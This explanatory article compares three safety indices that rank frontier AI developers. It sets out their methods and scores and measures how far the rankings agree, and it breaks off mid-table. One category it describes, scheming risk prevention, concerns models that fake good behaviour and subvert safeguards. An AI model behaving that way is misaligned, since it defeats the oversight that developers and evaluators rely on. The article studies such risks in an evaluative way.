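# Why Safety Indices Rank Frontier AI Developers in a Similar Order

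## How the three indices rate AI developers

A safety index publicly rates several AI developers against stated safety criteria. Three such indices compared the leading companies between 2024 and 2026: the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index (the FLI Index), the ratings of the nonprofit SaferAI, and AI Lab Watch, a website run by one person. Their rankings largely agree. Anthropic, which makes Claude, nearly always comes first. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, usually come next, while Meta, Elon Musk's company xAI and the Chinese developers usually come last.

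The three indices may rank companies in a similar order because the companies differ in how carefully they work, and all three sets of raters noticed the same differences. Another possible explanation is that the raters read the same company documents with similar criteria and a similar outlook. Weighing these explanations requires some knowledge of how each index turns evidence into a score, and the three use quite different methods.

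### Developers, documents and grades

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. There is no agreed cutoff, so each index uses its own.

The ratings depend heavily on two kinds of company document. The first is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will identify and limit severe risks from its most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a policy that sets out the company's risk management practices and justifies how they keep risk at an acceptable level. A typical framework lists the dangers the company watches for, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, sets the level of capability at which extra protections apply, and describes who decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation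 group METR, also includes conditions for halting development and a timetable for testing among the common elements. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework.

The second is the system card, also called a model card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, for example, Anthropic describes how nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed the model for help with known weapons, according to the evidence sheets in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A card reports what the company did for one model, whereas a framework contains promises about future models, which the company may not keep. xAI released Grok 4 without a card, as Stelling and colleagues note, although its framework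 committed the company to sharing evaluation results. California's SB 53 now gives both documents some legal basis by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

A company's grade measures it against a fixed standard, while its rank compares it with the other companies. In the Summer 2026 edition of the FLI Index, Anthropic ranked first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3. OpenAI ranked second in both that edition and the previous one, but its grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28. Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps between companies. In Summer 2026, fifth-place Z.ai and sixth-place Alibaba Cloud were 0.01 points apart, while third-place Google DeepMind was 0.69 points ahead of fourth-place Meta.

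In all three indices, raters score each company against the criteria rather than ranking the companies. The order comes only from sorting the results.

### The FLI Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. It has published four editions of its index, the latest in July 2026.

That edition covers nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. Future of Life Institute (FLI) staff chose them using the 11 April 2026 standings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. They also considered whether a company was still investing in frontier systems, and they wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment.

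FLI staff then gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it was public: system cards, research papers, policy documents, benchmark results, news reports and testimony. Staff preferred primary sources from the companies and used investigative journalism for practices the companies had not disclosed. They also emailed each company a 35-question survey, with nearly half the questions about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but the other four companies did not.

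Staff sorted this material under 37 indicators, meaning single items on which an index collects evidence or gives a score. The indicators fall into six groups, which FLI calls domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) looks at the tests a company ran on its current flagship model, including tests by outsiders and trials of whether the model helps people do harm.
- Current Harms (9) combines scores on safety benchmarks with matters such as user privacy, watermarking, reported incidents and military use.
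- Safety Frameworks (4) concerns the published policies, with an indicator structure that FLI took from SaferAI.
- Existential Safety (4) asks how the company plans to control systems that match or exceed human abilities, and what safety research it publishes or supports.
- Governance and Accountability (4) deals with company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10) ranges from the publication of system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, to the company's stance on regulation. One of its ten indicators is whether the company answered FLI's survey.

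Seven outside experts graded the evidence. Five are academics in computer science or related fields: David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng. Robert Trager directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a youth advocacy group. Each received the full evidence sheets and a description of China's regulatory setting, to help them judge companies that work under different rules. Reviewers graded only domains close to their expertise, so the number of graders can vary by domain.

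Each reviewer gives one letter grade to a whole domain, without grading each indicator separately or combining them with fixed weights. Reviewers can therefore weigh the indicators differently. One might base the Governance grade mostly on whistleblower protection, and another mostly on legal structure. FLI converts the letters to numbers (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, and so on down to 0 for an F), averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domains. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66, for example, combines domain grades that range from D+ for Existential Safety to B+ for Information Sharing.

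Each domain supplies a sixth of the overall score, even though Existential Safety has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain evenly, one Existential Safety indicator would count for about 4% of the overall score and one Information Sharing indicator for under 2%.

The grading sheets set absolute standards of performance, so in principle every company could earn an A or an F. The report's appendices contain all the evidence, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot trace how the evidence led to a grade. They cannot tell, for example, whether a C came from seven reviewers who agreed or from a panel split between B and D. FLI concedes that expert discretion can conflict with consistency across reviewers and domains. It also says that it cannot verify what companies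 report and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

The index has changed shape since it began, as the following table shows.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 |

The largest cut came after the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024). Later changes were smaller but changed what the domains cover. The Summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) counted lobbying under Governance and Accountability and included two tests of how well models withstand attack under Current Harms. The Winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) dropped both attack tests, added a new set of benchmarks, and moved policy engagement to Information Sharing. That domain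 grew from six indicators to ten, mostly by adding public pledges that a company either had or had not signed. The two additions in Summer 2026, on major safety incidents and military use, went into Current Harms.

Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell served on the panel for all four editions. Yoshua Bengio and Atoosa Kasirzadeh took part only in the first, Jessica Newman in the first three, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in the two 2025 editions. Li and Zeng joined in Winter 2025 and Trager in Summer 2026. A change in a company's result between editions can therefore reflect different judges as well as new evidence or different indicators, although more than half of the current panel has served since the first edition.

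### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, which Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes as a nonprofit based in France, specializes in risk management. Its approach comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where firms are expected to state how much risk they accept and show that their safeguards keep risk below that level. Its first ratings, in 2024, used three dimensions and a scale from 0 to 5. SaferAI left out internal governance for fear of counting the same strengths twice. The current method adds governance as a fourth dimension and uses percentages.

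The paper by Stelling and colleagues, all of whom worked at SaferAI, covers the twelve companies that promised at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and did so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. It leaves out companies without a framework rather than giving them a zero. DeepSeek and Alibaba are missing for that reason, as are Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which made the promise in Seoul but had not published a framework when SaferAI did its assessment. The ratings therefore can't be used to check directly where the FLI Index places Chinese companies.

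SaferAI counts only the text of a company's framework as evidence. It dropped system cards and research papers, which its 2024 ratings had included, partly because a framework is a standing commitment, while a card may record something a company did once. It also wanted to be fair to companies that publish less. The paper acknowledges that a company with careful internal practices will score poorly if its framework lacks detail, and that a company will score well for detailed promises even if it breaks them.

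The assessors scored each framework on 65 criteria in four dimensions, each worth 25% of the total:

- risk identification, which covers known dangers, the search for unknown ones, and models of how harm could come about;
- risk analysis and evaluation, which asks how much risk the company will accept and what measurable thresholds follow from that;
- risk treatment, meaning the safeguards themselves and the monitoring of whether they work;
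- risk governance, which concerns who decides, who may object, and who audits.

One researcher initially scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies. SaferAI published the reasoning for each of the 780 scores (12 companies on 65 criteria), with quotations from the company's framework. Readers who doubt a score can therefore check the passage it was based on, which they can't do for an individual reviewer's grade in the FLI Index.

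Criterion 4.3.2 covers whether the company involves external auditors. The table below gives a shortened version of SaferAI's general description of each level and lists the companies that reached it on this criterion.

| Score | What earns it | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No mention | NVIDIA |
| 10% | A bare reference with almost no detail | Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |
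| 25% | Early signs of a plan, sparse detail | Cohere |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps | Amazon, OpenAI |
| 75% | Substantial detail, minor gaps | Anthropic |
| 90% | Comprehensive and mature | G42 |
| 100% | Exemplary in every respect | None |

Much of the difference comes from how firm a company's commitments are. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic both firmly commit to having a third party review whether they comply with their own frameworks. Other companies commit only to security audits, or use wording such as "as deemed appropriate", which leaves the decision with them. SaferAI marks such wording down throughout because it holds that outsiders cannot hold a company to something it only might do. A score of 90% on the third-party review criterion does not show whether the auditors are competent or independent, a limitation that Stelling and colleagues illustrate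 with this criterion. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

Each criterion's score is then weighted to calculate the overall score. External audit makes up half of the audit group, which makes up a fifth of risk governance, which is a quarter of the total. The criterion is therefore worth 2.5% of a company's overall score, and a rise from 10% to 90% on it adds two percentage points. This could change the ranking, because several companies in the middle of the table are within two points of each other.

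A score of 100% on this scale represents what risk management in high-risk industries would demand, a benchmark the paper calls aspirational. Anthropic had the highest score, at 34%. To estimate what is currently achievable, SaferAI also combined the best score any company had earned on each criterion, and this hypothetical company scored 54%. Anthropic's score is therefore low against the benchmark, but nearly two-thirds of what the industry as a whole has shown to be possible on paper.

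The scores in the paper apply to specific versions of each developer's documents. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Version 3 appeared in February 2026, after the assessment period closed. SaferAI has continued to update its online ratings, most recently in July 2026 according to FLI.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman produced AI Lab Watch alone, choosing the criteria, setting the weights, reading the evidence and assigning the scores. The launch post described the project as unincorporated, unfunded and unaffiliated with any organisation. The motive stated on its front page is a worry that powerful future AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe.

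In May 2025, AI Lab Watch replaced its original scorecard with one rewritten from scratch. The new scorecard covers seven companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek) and considers any public information about what they do, so its evidence is broader than SaferAI's but excludes the company survey that FLI uses. It groups its criteria into seven weighted categories, which AI Lab Watch describes roughly as follows.

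| Category | Weight | What a company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | Test whether models have dangerous capabilities, or how close they are |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | Prepare for models that fake good behaviour and subvert safeguards |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | Publish research on extreme risks and help outside researchers |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | Prepare to stop users from causing catastrophic harm |
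| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | Prepare to protect models from the most capable attackers |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | Share information on incidents, risks and capabilities |
| Planning | 6% | Plan for dangerous capabilities arriving soon |

Stein-Perlman weighted each criterion by how important he thought it was for safety at the time and by how much it reveals about a company. The list is narrower than the FLI Index and focuses more on catastrophic risk. It has no category for privacy, whistleblowing or present-day harms.

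AI Lab Watch's overall score is a weighted average, so a category's influence on the order depends on how much companies' scores differ as well as on its weight. In July 2025 Anthropic scored 44% on risk assessment and 68% on safety research, and after weighting, those two categories contributed about 21 of its 27 total points. Preventing scheming has the second-largest weight, but every company scored between 2% and 8% on it, so it could separate the best and worst companies by barely more than one point. The order depends mainly on which companies test models for dangerous capabilities and which publish safety research, because those are the heavily weighted categories in which scores differ a lot.

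Stein-Perlman never claimed much precision for the scores. The front page says "I endorse the words more than the numbers" and describes the scores and weights as largely judgment calls. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) said more bluntly that he didn't feel great about the numbers and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. One commenter, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, asked why the site then displayed so many numbers. The reply was that they convey real information and are better than any existing substitute. Another commenter asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would actually mean. The front page explains what companies should do in each category but doesn't describe what any percentage means, whereas SaferAI defines seven levels in words. The numbers are safer to use for comparing companies within a category than for measuring how much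 safety work each has done.

AI Lab Watch's scores changed slightly over the summer of 2025. Meta and xAI each rose from 1% for risk assessment in July to 6% in a later version of the page. In that version, Stein-Perlman also writes that maintenance stopped in September 2025 but might resume or pass to someone else. All the flagship models in FLI's Summer 2026 evidence came out after that date, so the AI Lab Watch ranking reflects an earlier generation of models and company documents.

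## Lining up the rankings and measuring their agreement

In July 2025 Anthropic scored 2.64 in the FLI Index, 35% in SaferAI's ratings and 27% on AI Lab Watch. Comparing these scores directly is of little use because the scales have different maximums and meanings. The indices can still be compared by the order in which they rank the companies.

### The published results

All three raters published their first results in 2024 and then changed their methods, so the table begins with the July 2025 results.

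| Date | Index | Companies from best to worst, with scores |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July 2025 | AI Lab Watch | Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, xAI 3%, Microsoft 3%, DeepSeek 1% |
| 17 July 2025 | FLI Index, Summer 2025 | Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10, Google DeepMind 1.76, xAI 1.23, Meta 1.06, Z.ai 0.62, DeepSeek 0.37 |
| 17 July 2025 | SaferAI | Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 18% |
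| December 2025 | FLI Index, Winter 2025 | Anthropic 2.67, OpenAI 2.31, Google DeepMind 2.08, xAI 1.17, Z.ai 1.12, Meta 1.10, DeepSeek 1.02, Alibaba Cloud 0.98 |
| December 2025 | SaferAI (paper) | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 18%, Amazon 18%, xAI 16%, NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10%, Cohere 8% |
| July 2026 | FLI Index, Summer 2026 | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32, Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47, Mistral 0.33 |

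The 2024 results fit the same broad picture but are hard to line up with the later ones. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) presented the first scorecard as a beta version. SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, also covered companies' red teaming (technical efforts to find flaws in models), as TIME reported. Google DeepMind ranked second in those ratings, and OpenAI overtook it in July 2025. *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (Future of Life Institute, 2024) gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C, and Meta an F.

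Anthropic comes first in every row of the table. SaferAI's website still ranked it first in June 2026, at 35%, according to beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* Its lead varies a good deal. On AI Lab Watch it led Google DeepMind by six points, while SaferAI had it ahead of OpenAI by two points in July 2025 and by one point in the December paper.

OpenAI comes second in every row except AI Lab Watch, where it is third. Google DeepMind has held third place in the FLI Index since Summer 2025, but its position elsewhere ranges from second on AI Lab Watch to fifth in SaferAI's paper. Meta and xAI rank below OpenAI everywhere, but SaferAI has twice put Meta narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind.

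The largest rank changes in the table occurred within a single index, the FLI Index, between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, and its score increased by 0.22. xAI dropped from fourth to seventh as its score fell by 0.52. Alibaba Cloud climbed from eighth to sixth even though its score fell, because the scores of xAI and DeepSeek fell further.

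These moves were all below the top three, which kept their places. The next five companies in Winter 2025 were xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Five companies form ten pairs, and the Summer 2026 edition kept the order of five pairs and reversed the other five. Two random orderings would also agree on five pairs, on average. Knowing how FLI's panel ordered these companies in December 2025 was therefore no help in predicting how it would order them seven months later, even though most of the panel stayed the same.

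That is less surprising given how small the gaps are. In Winter 2025 the five companies scored between 0.98 and 1.17. The Future of Life Institute emphasized the wide gap above this group rather than the order within it. "Anthropic first, then OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then everyone else" is a fair summary of the FLI Index since mid-2025, but any claim about the order within the last group needs a date.

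The last changes on AI Lab Watch made little difference to its ranking. Meta and xAI each rose five points on risk assessment. That would add about 1.4 points to each company's total, leaving Meta ahead of xAI and both far behind OpenAI.

### Who ranks the Chinese developers

The claim that Chinese developers trail comes almost entirely from the FLI Index. FLI has graded Z.ai in every edition, DeepSeek since Summer 2025 and Alibaba Cloud since Winter 2025. Stein-Perlman scored only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, and SaferAI scored none.

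SaferAI leaves out companies that have not published a framework. This excludes the Chinese companies in the FLI Index, as well as 01.AI and Minimax, which Stelling and colleagues list among the companies that had not kept their Seoul promise. Entering all of them as zeros would put them last, but the zeros would record only that a document is missing. The FLI Index already takes the absence of a framework into account, so adding the zeros would count the same fact twice.

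DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer that two of the indices have rated. It ranked last in both in July 2025, scoring 0.37 from FLI and 1% from AI Lab Watch. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each have a rating from only one index.

FLI's own results don't consistently put Chinese companies at the bottom either. Z.ai came fifth of eight in Winter 2025, just ahead of Meta. In Summer 2026 it came fifth of nine, and both it and Alibaba Cloud finished above xAI. Three companies failed in that edition, and FLI pointed out that one was American (xAI), one Chinese (DeepSeek) and one European (Mistral). But no Chinese company has come near the top three in any edition since mid-2025. In Summer 2026 Z.ai was 1.13 points behind Google DeepMind.

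When both Chinese companies failed in Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute cautioned that its criteria reward self-governance and information sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It added that China already regulates advanced AI, so companies there have less reason to govern themselves. A second index with different criteria could test how much this matters, but none exists yet.

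### Choosing what to compare

A measure of agreement between the indices depends on which editions and companies it includes and how it treats companies with nearly equal scores.

The editions compared should come from about the same time. If two indices disagree about xAI and one appeared a year after the other, the reason may only be that xAI changed. July 2025 is by far the best date available. AI Lab Watch described its scores as current on 13 July, and FLI and SaferAI both published on 17 July (for SaferAI, the Thursday before Semafor covered its report). The match is still imperfect because FLI gathered its evidence between 24 March and 24 June and finished scoring in early July, so its grades do not reflect xAI's release of Grok 4 that month.

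The comparison should also use only companies that all the indices rate, and rank those companies again. Google DeepMind is fifth in SaferAI's paper, but one of the companies above it is G42, which neither of the other indices covers. Among the companies common to all three indices, Google DeepMind is fourth. SaferAI rates seven companies that are missing from the FLI Index, and the latest FLI Index rates four that are missing from SaferAI's paper. All three indices have rated only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

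This restriction makes the indices look less alike than a longer list would. FLI and AI Lab Watch both placed DeepSeek last in July 2025, and including it would add five pairs of companies on which they agree. Companies that every index ranks at the top or bottom raise any measure of agreement, but they don't show whether the indices agree on the harder comparisons in between.

Near-ties are harder to handle, because a ranking treats a gap of 0.01 the same as a gap of 1.00. In Winter 2025, xAI led Meta by 0.07 points in FLI's overall score, which is the average of six domain scores. Meta would have drawn level if the panel's average for it had been 0.42 points higher in any one domain, a little more than the step from a D to a D+. In Summer 2025 the gap between the two companies was 0.17, equivalent to about a full letter grade in one domain.

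On AI Lab Watch, xAI and Microsoft both have a published total of 3%. Recalculating from the category scores and weights gives 2.93% for xAI and 2.85% for Microsoft. But the category scores are themselves rounded to whole percentages, which can shift a total by up to half a point, so the two are best treated as tied.

The near-tie for first place matters more than the others. In SaferAI's December paper, OpenAI leads Anthropic on risk identification (32% to 26%) and on risk analysis and evaluation (28% to 21%), while Anthropic leads on risk treatment (41% to 38%) and governance (49% to 35%). With the four dimensions weighted equally, Anthropic leads by one point overall. Without governance, which SaferAI's first ratings lacked, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 29%.

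There is no correct cutoff for treating two scores as equal. A reasonable approach is to calculate agreement from the published order, then check how much the result changes when two developers with close scores are tied or swapped.

### The agreement in July 2025

The table below re-ranks the five companies common to all three rankings. The last column adds up each company's three ranks, so a lower sum means a better overall position.

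| Company | FLI Index | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 |

Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two orders by going through the companies in pairs. A pair counts as an agreement if both indices put the same company ahead, and as a reversal if they don't. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of reversals, divided by the number of pairs:

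tau = (agreements − reversals) / (number of pairs)

Identical orders give 1, and exactly opposite orders give −1. A value of 0 means there are as many agreements as reversals, as with FLI's lower five companies between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026.

Five companies make ten pairs, and FLI and SaferAI order two of them differently. FLI put Google DeepMind and xAI above Meta, while SaferAI put both below it. The two rankings agree on the other eight pairs, so tau is (8 − 2) / 10, or 0.6.

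FLI and AI Lab Watch also rank two pairs in opposite orders: OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Meta and xAI. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch do the same with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and with Google DeepMind and Meta. Tau is 0.6 for both comparisons.

All three comparisons give the same number because any two indices disagree on two pairs of companies. Sorting the companies in the table by rank sum gives the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI. Each index differs from this order by one swap of neighbours: Meta and xAI in FLI, Google DeepMind and Meta in SaferAI, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind in Stein-Perlman. All three indices agree on seven of the ten pairs, four of which involve Anthropic.

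Tau ignores how strongly the raters disagree. SaferAI scored Meta two points above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch scored Google DeepMind sixteen points above Meta, and tau counts this as one reversed pair. Stelling and colleagues point out that their order for this pair differs from that of the other two indices, and they attribute this to their exclusive focus on written commitments.

Kendall's W measures the agreement among all three rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. It uses each company's rank sum, the total of its three ranks. These sums would be 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 if the raters agreed completely, which is the widest possible spread, and would all be 9 if the rankings cancelled out. W compares the actual spread with the widest possible one.

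The calculation takes each company's distance from 9, squares it and adds up the results. The distances are −6 for Anthropic, −2 for OpenAI, 0 for Google DeepMind, 3 for Meta and 5 for xAI. Their squares are 36, 4, 0, 9 and 25, which add up to 74. Complete agreement would have given 36 + 9 + 0 + 9 + 36, or 90. W is therefore 74 / 90, or about 0.82. The general formula for *m* raters and *n* companies, where *S* is the sum of squares, is:

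W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

With three raters and five companies this is (12 × 74) / (9 × 120), which is again 0.82.

Unrelated rankings usually produce a W above 0, because some companies get good ranks from several raters by luck, which spreads out the rank sums. With three raters, the average W under random ordering is one-third. The July 2025 value of 0.82 is well above that, but it is not as close to perfect agreement as it might seem to a reader who assumes that random rankings give a W of 0.

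### How much the figure depends on the choices

The following table recalculates W under other choices, changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the July 2025 comparison | W |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| Use FLI's letter grades, which tie Meta and xAI at D | 0.86 |
| Put OpenAI first and Anthropic second in SaferAI's order | 0.76 |
| Use FLI's Summer 2026 order in place of Summer 2025 | 0.89 |
| Add DeepSeek, with an assumed last place from SaferAI | 0.90 |
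| Leave out Anthropic | 0.64 |
| Leave out any one of the other four companies | 0.78 to 0.91 |

Using letter grades removes FLI's one departure from the combined order, since xAI and Meta both had a D. Tau-b, the usual version of tau for ties, leaves the tied pair out of the numerator. It also replaces the ten pairs in the denominator with the square root of 9 × 10, because one order has nine untied pairs and the other has ten. FLI's agreement with each of the other indices is then (8 − 1) / 9.49, or 0.74, which is higher than the agreement calculated from FLI's decimal scores.

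The 2026 figure combines rankings from different dates. FLI's Summer 2026 edition puts these five companies in exactly the combined order of the year before, so substituting it raises W from 0.82 to 0.89. This rise doesn't show that the indices converged, because SaferAI's and AI Lab Watch's orders are still those of July 2025. SaferAI's December 2025 paper and the Winter 2025 FLI Index do match in date, and their orders for the five companies are the same as in July, so tau is still 0.6.

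Removing Anthropic has the largest effect, because the raters agree more about Anthropic than about the order of the rest. The remaining four companies have rank sums of 4, 6, 9 and 11, where complete agreement would give 3, 6, 9 and 12. The squared distances from the average of 7.5 add up to 29 out of a possible 45, so Kendall's W is 0.64. Each tau falls from 0.6 to 0.33, because there are still two reversed pairs, but out of six rather than ten.

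There is no reason to exclude Anthropic from the main figure, as its position is a result like any other. However, the recalculation separates the claim that the raters all prefer the same company from the claim that they rank its competitors similarly. The 0.82 figure combines both claims, and the evidence for the second is considerably weaker.

### What five companies can establish

If the three raters had each ranked the five companies independently and at random, the second and third would each have had a 1 in 5 chance of choosing the same top company as the first. The chance that all three would agree on first place, whichever company it was, is therefore 1 in 25, or 4%. The chance that all three would choose Anthropic is 1 in 125, but that figure would be appropriate only for someone who had named Anthropic before seeing the results.

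The same reasoning works for the whole order. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, so if we hold the first index's ranking fixed, the other two can combine in 120 × 120, or 14,400, ways. About 1.5% of these combinations give a W of 0.82 or more, so luck is a poor explanation for the three indices' agreement on all five companies.

With Anthropic excluded, the four remaining companies can be ordered in 24 ways, which gives 576 combinations of rankings. Of these, 85 have a W of at least 0.64, so random ordering would match or exceed the observed agreement about 15% of the time. This is above the usual 5% threshold for treating a result as more than chance.

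Agreement between just two indices is even weaker evidence. Of the 120 possible orders of five companies, 14 differ from a given order by at most two reversed pairs, so two random rankings would have a tau of 0.6 or higher about 12% of the time. The agreement stands out from chance only when all three indices are compared together.

The main difficulty is that each company has a large effect on the result. With five companies, reversing one pair changes tau by 0.2, so tau can't fall between 0.6 and 0.8 unless there are ties. The shared first place is just as fragile, because it depends on Anthropic's two-point lead over OpenAI in SaferAI's ratings. If those two had changed places, there would have been no unanimous winner whose probability could be calculated.

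More editions do not solve this problem, because a rater scoring much the same material again will mostly repeat its first result. Anthropic leads in all six rows of the results table, but treating the rows as independent rankings would give absurdly small probabilities of chance agreement. Three of the rows come from FLI, whose panel kept many of its members and whose indicators overlap heavily from one edition to the next. Two come from SaferAI, which scored largely the same documents against the same 65 criteria both times.

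We also can't enlarge the sample by finding more frontier developers, because only a handful exist. The practical way to get a stronger test would be for the indices to rate more of the same companies. SaferAI already rates Microsoft and Amazon, and FLI already rates several companies that SaferAI could score if they published frameworks.

These probabilities compare the results with what we would expect if the raters had ordered companies at random and independently, which nobody seriously proposes. Even a much larger sample would not show why the raters agree. They could agree because some companies are more careful than others, or because the raters read the same documents with similar priorities, and either cause would produce a high W.

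## Finding out why the middle places change

In July 2025, each index ordered one pair of companies differently from the other two indices. SaferAI ranked Meta above Google DeepMind, AI Lab Watch ranked Google DeepMind above OpenAI, and the FLI Index ranked xAI above Meta.

How much a disagreement matters depends on its cause. Two indices that measure different things can rank a pair of companies in opposite orders and both be right. If two raters judged the same document and reached opposite conclusions, either one of them misread it or the criteria leave a lot to judgment.

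### Scope, measurement and weight

Finance researchers have studied the same problem in ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance conduct, known as ESG ratings. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, found an average correlation of only 0.54 between the ESG ratings of six major agencies, while credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. They split the disagreement into three causes:

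- Scope is the set of topics a rating counts. One agency may include lobbying while another leaves it out.
- Measurement is how raters score a topic they both cover. One agency may judge labour practices by staff turnover, another by the number of court cases.
- Weight is how much each topic counts towards the overall rating.

The study used 2014 ratings of 924 firms that all six agencies covered, and the 709 indicators behind those ratings. Berg and colleagues sorted the indicators into 64 categories and averaged each agency's indicators within a category to get a category score. They then used regression to estimate how much weight each agency gave each category. These estimates reproduced the agencies' ratings with 79% to 99% accuracy.

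Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Part of the measurement problem was a halo effect, in which an agency that scored a firm highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the firm and the category.

The arithmetic is simple for two raters, A and B. If only one of them covers a topic, everything the topic adds to that rater's total is a difference of scope. If both cover it, the difference between their contributions has two parts:

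difference = (average weight × gap in scores) + (average score × gap in weights)

Suppose index A scores a company 40% on a topic with a weight of 30%, and index B scores it 20% on the same topic with a weight of 10%. The topic adds 12 points to the company's total in A and 2 in B. Of the 10-point difference, 4 points come from measurement (the 20-point gap in scores times the average weight of 20%) and 6 from weight (the 20-point gap in weights times the average score of 30%).

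The split depends on how broadly one defines a topic. Berg and colleagues note that if they had matched only identical indicators, all the disagreement would have counted as scope, because the agencies had none in common. The safety indices also rate too few companies for a regression, and FLI's reviewers use no fixed weights within a domain. But one can still take each reversed pair and ask which of the three causes could have produced it.

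### Google DeepMind and Meta

Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch put Meta far behind. The table below shows AI Lab Watch's category scores in July 2025.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
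| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all seven categories, so no choice of weights could put Meta ahead. Of its lead of about 16 points, 7.6 come from risk assessment (a 28-point gap times a weight of 27%) and 3.9 from safety research. SaferAI gives no credit for tests already run or research already published, so the obvious explanation for the change in places is that the indices cover different things.

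Stelling and colleagues give much the same explanation and name the commitments that made the difference. They say Meta's framework has more explicit risk modelling (step-by-step accounts of how a model could lead to a catastrophe) and more detailed commitments to monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

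We can check this using the paper's detailed score tables, which put the totals at 22% and 20%, a slightly wider gap than in its summary.

| Part of SaferAI's assessment | Share of total | Google DeepMind | Meta | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of known risks | 10% | 43% | 18% | Google DeepMind +2.5 |
| Risk modelling | 10% | 13% | 41% | Meta +2.8 |
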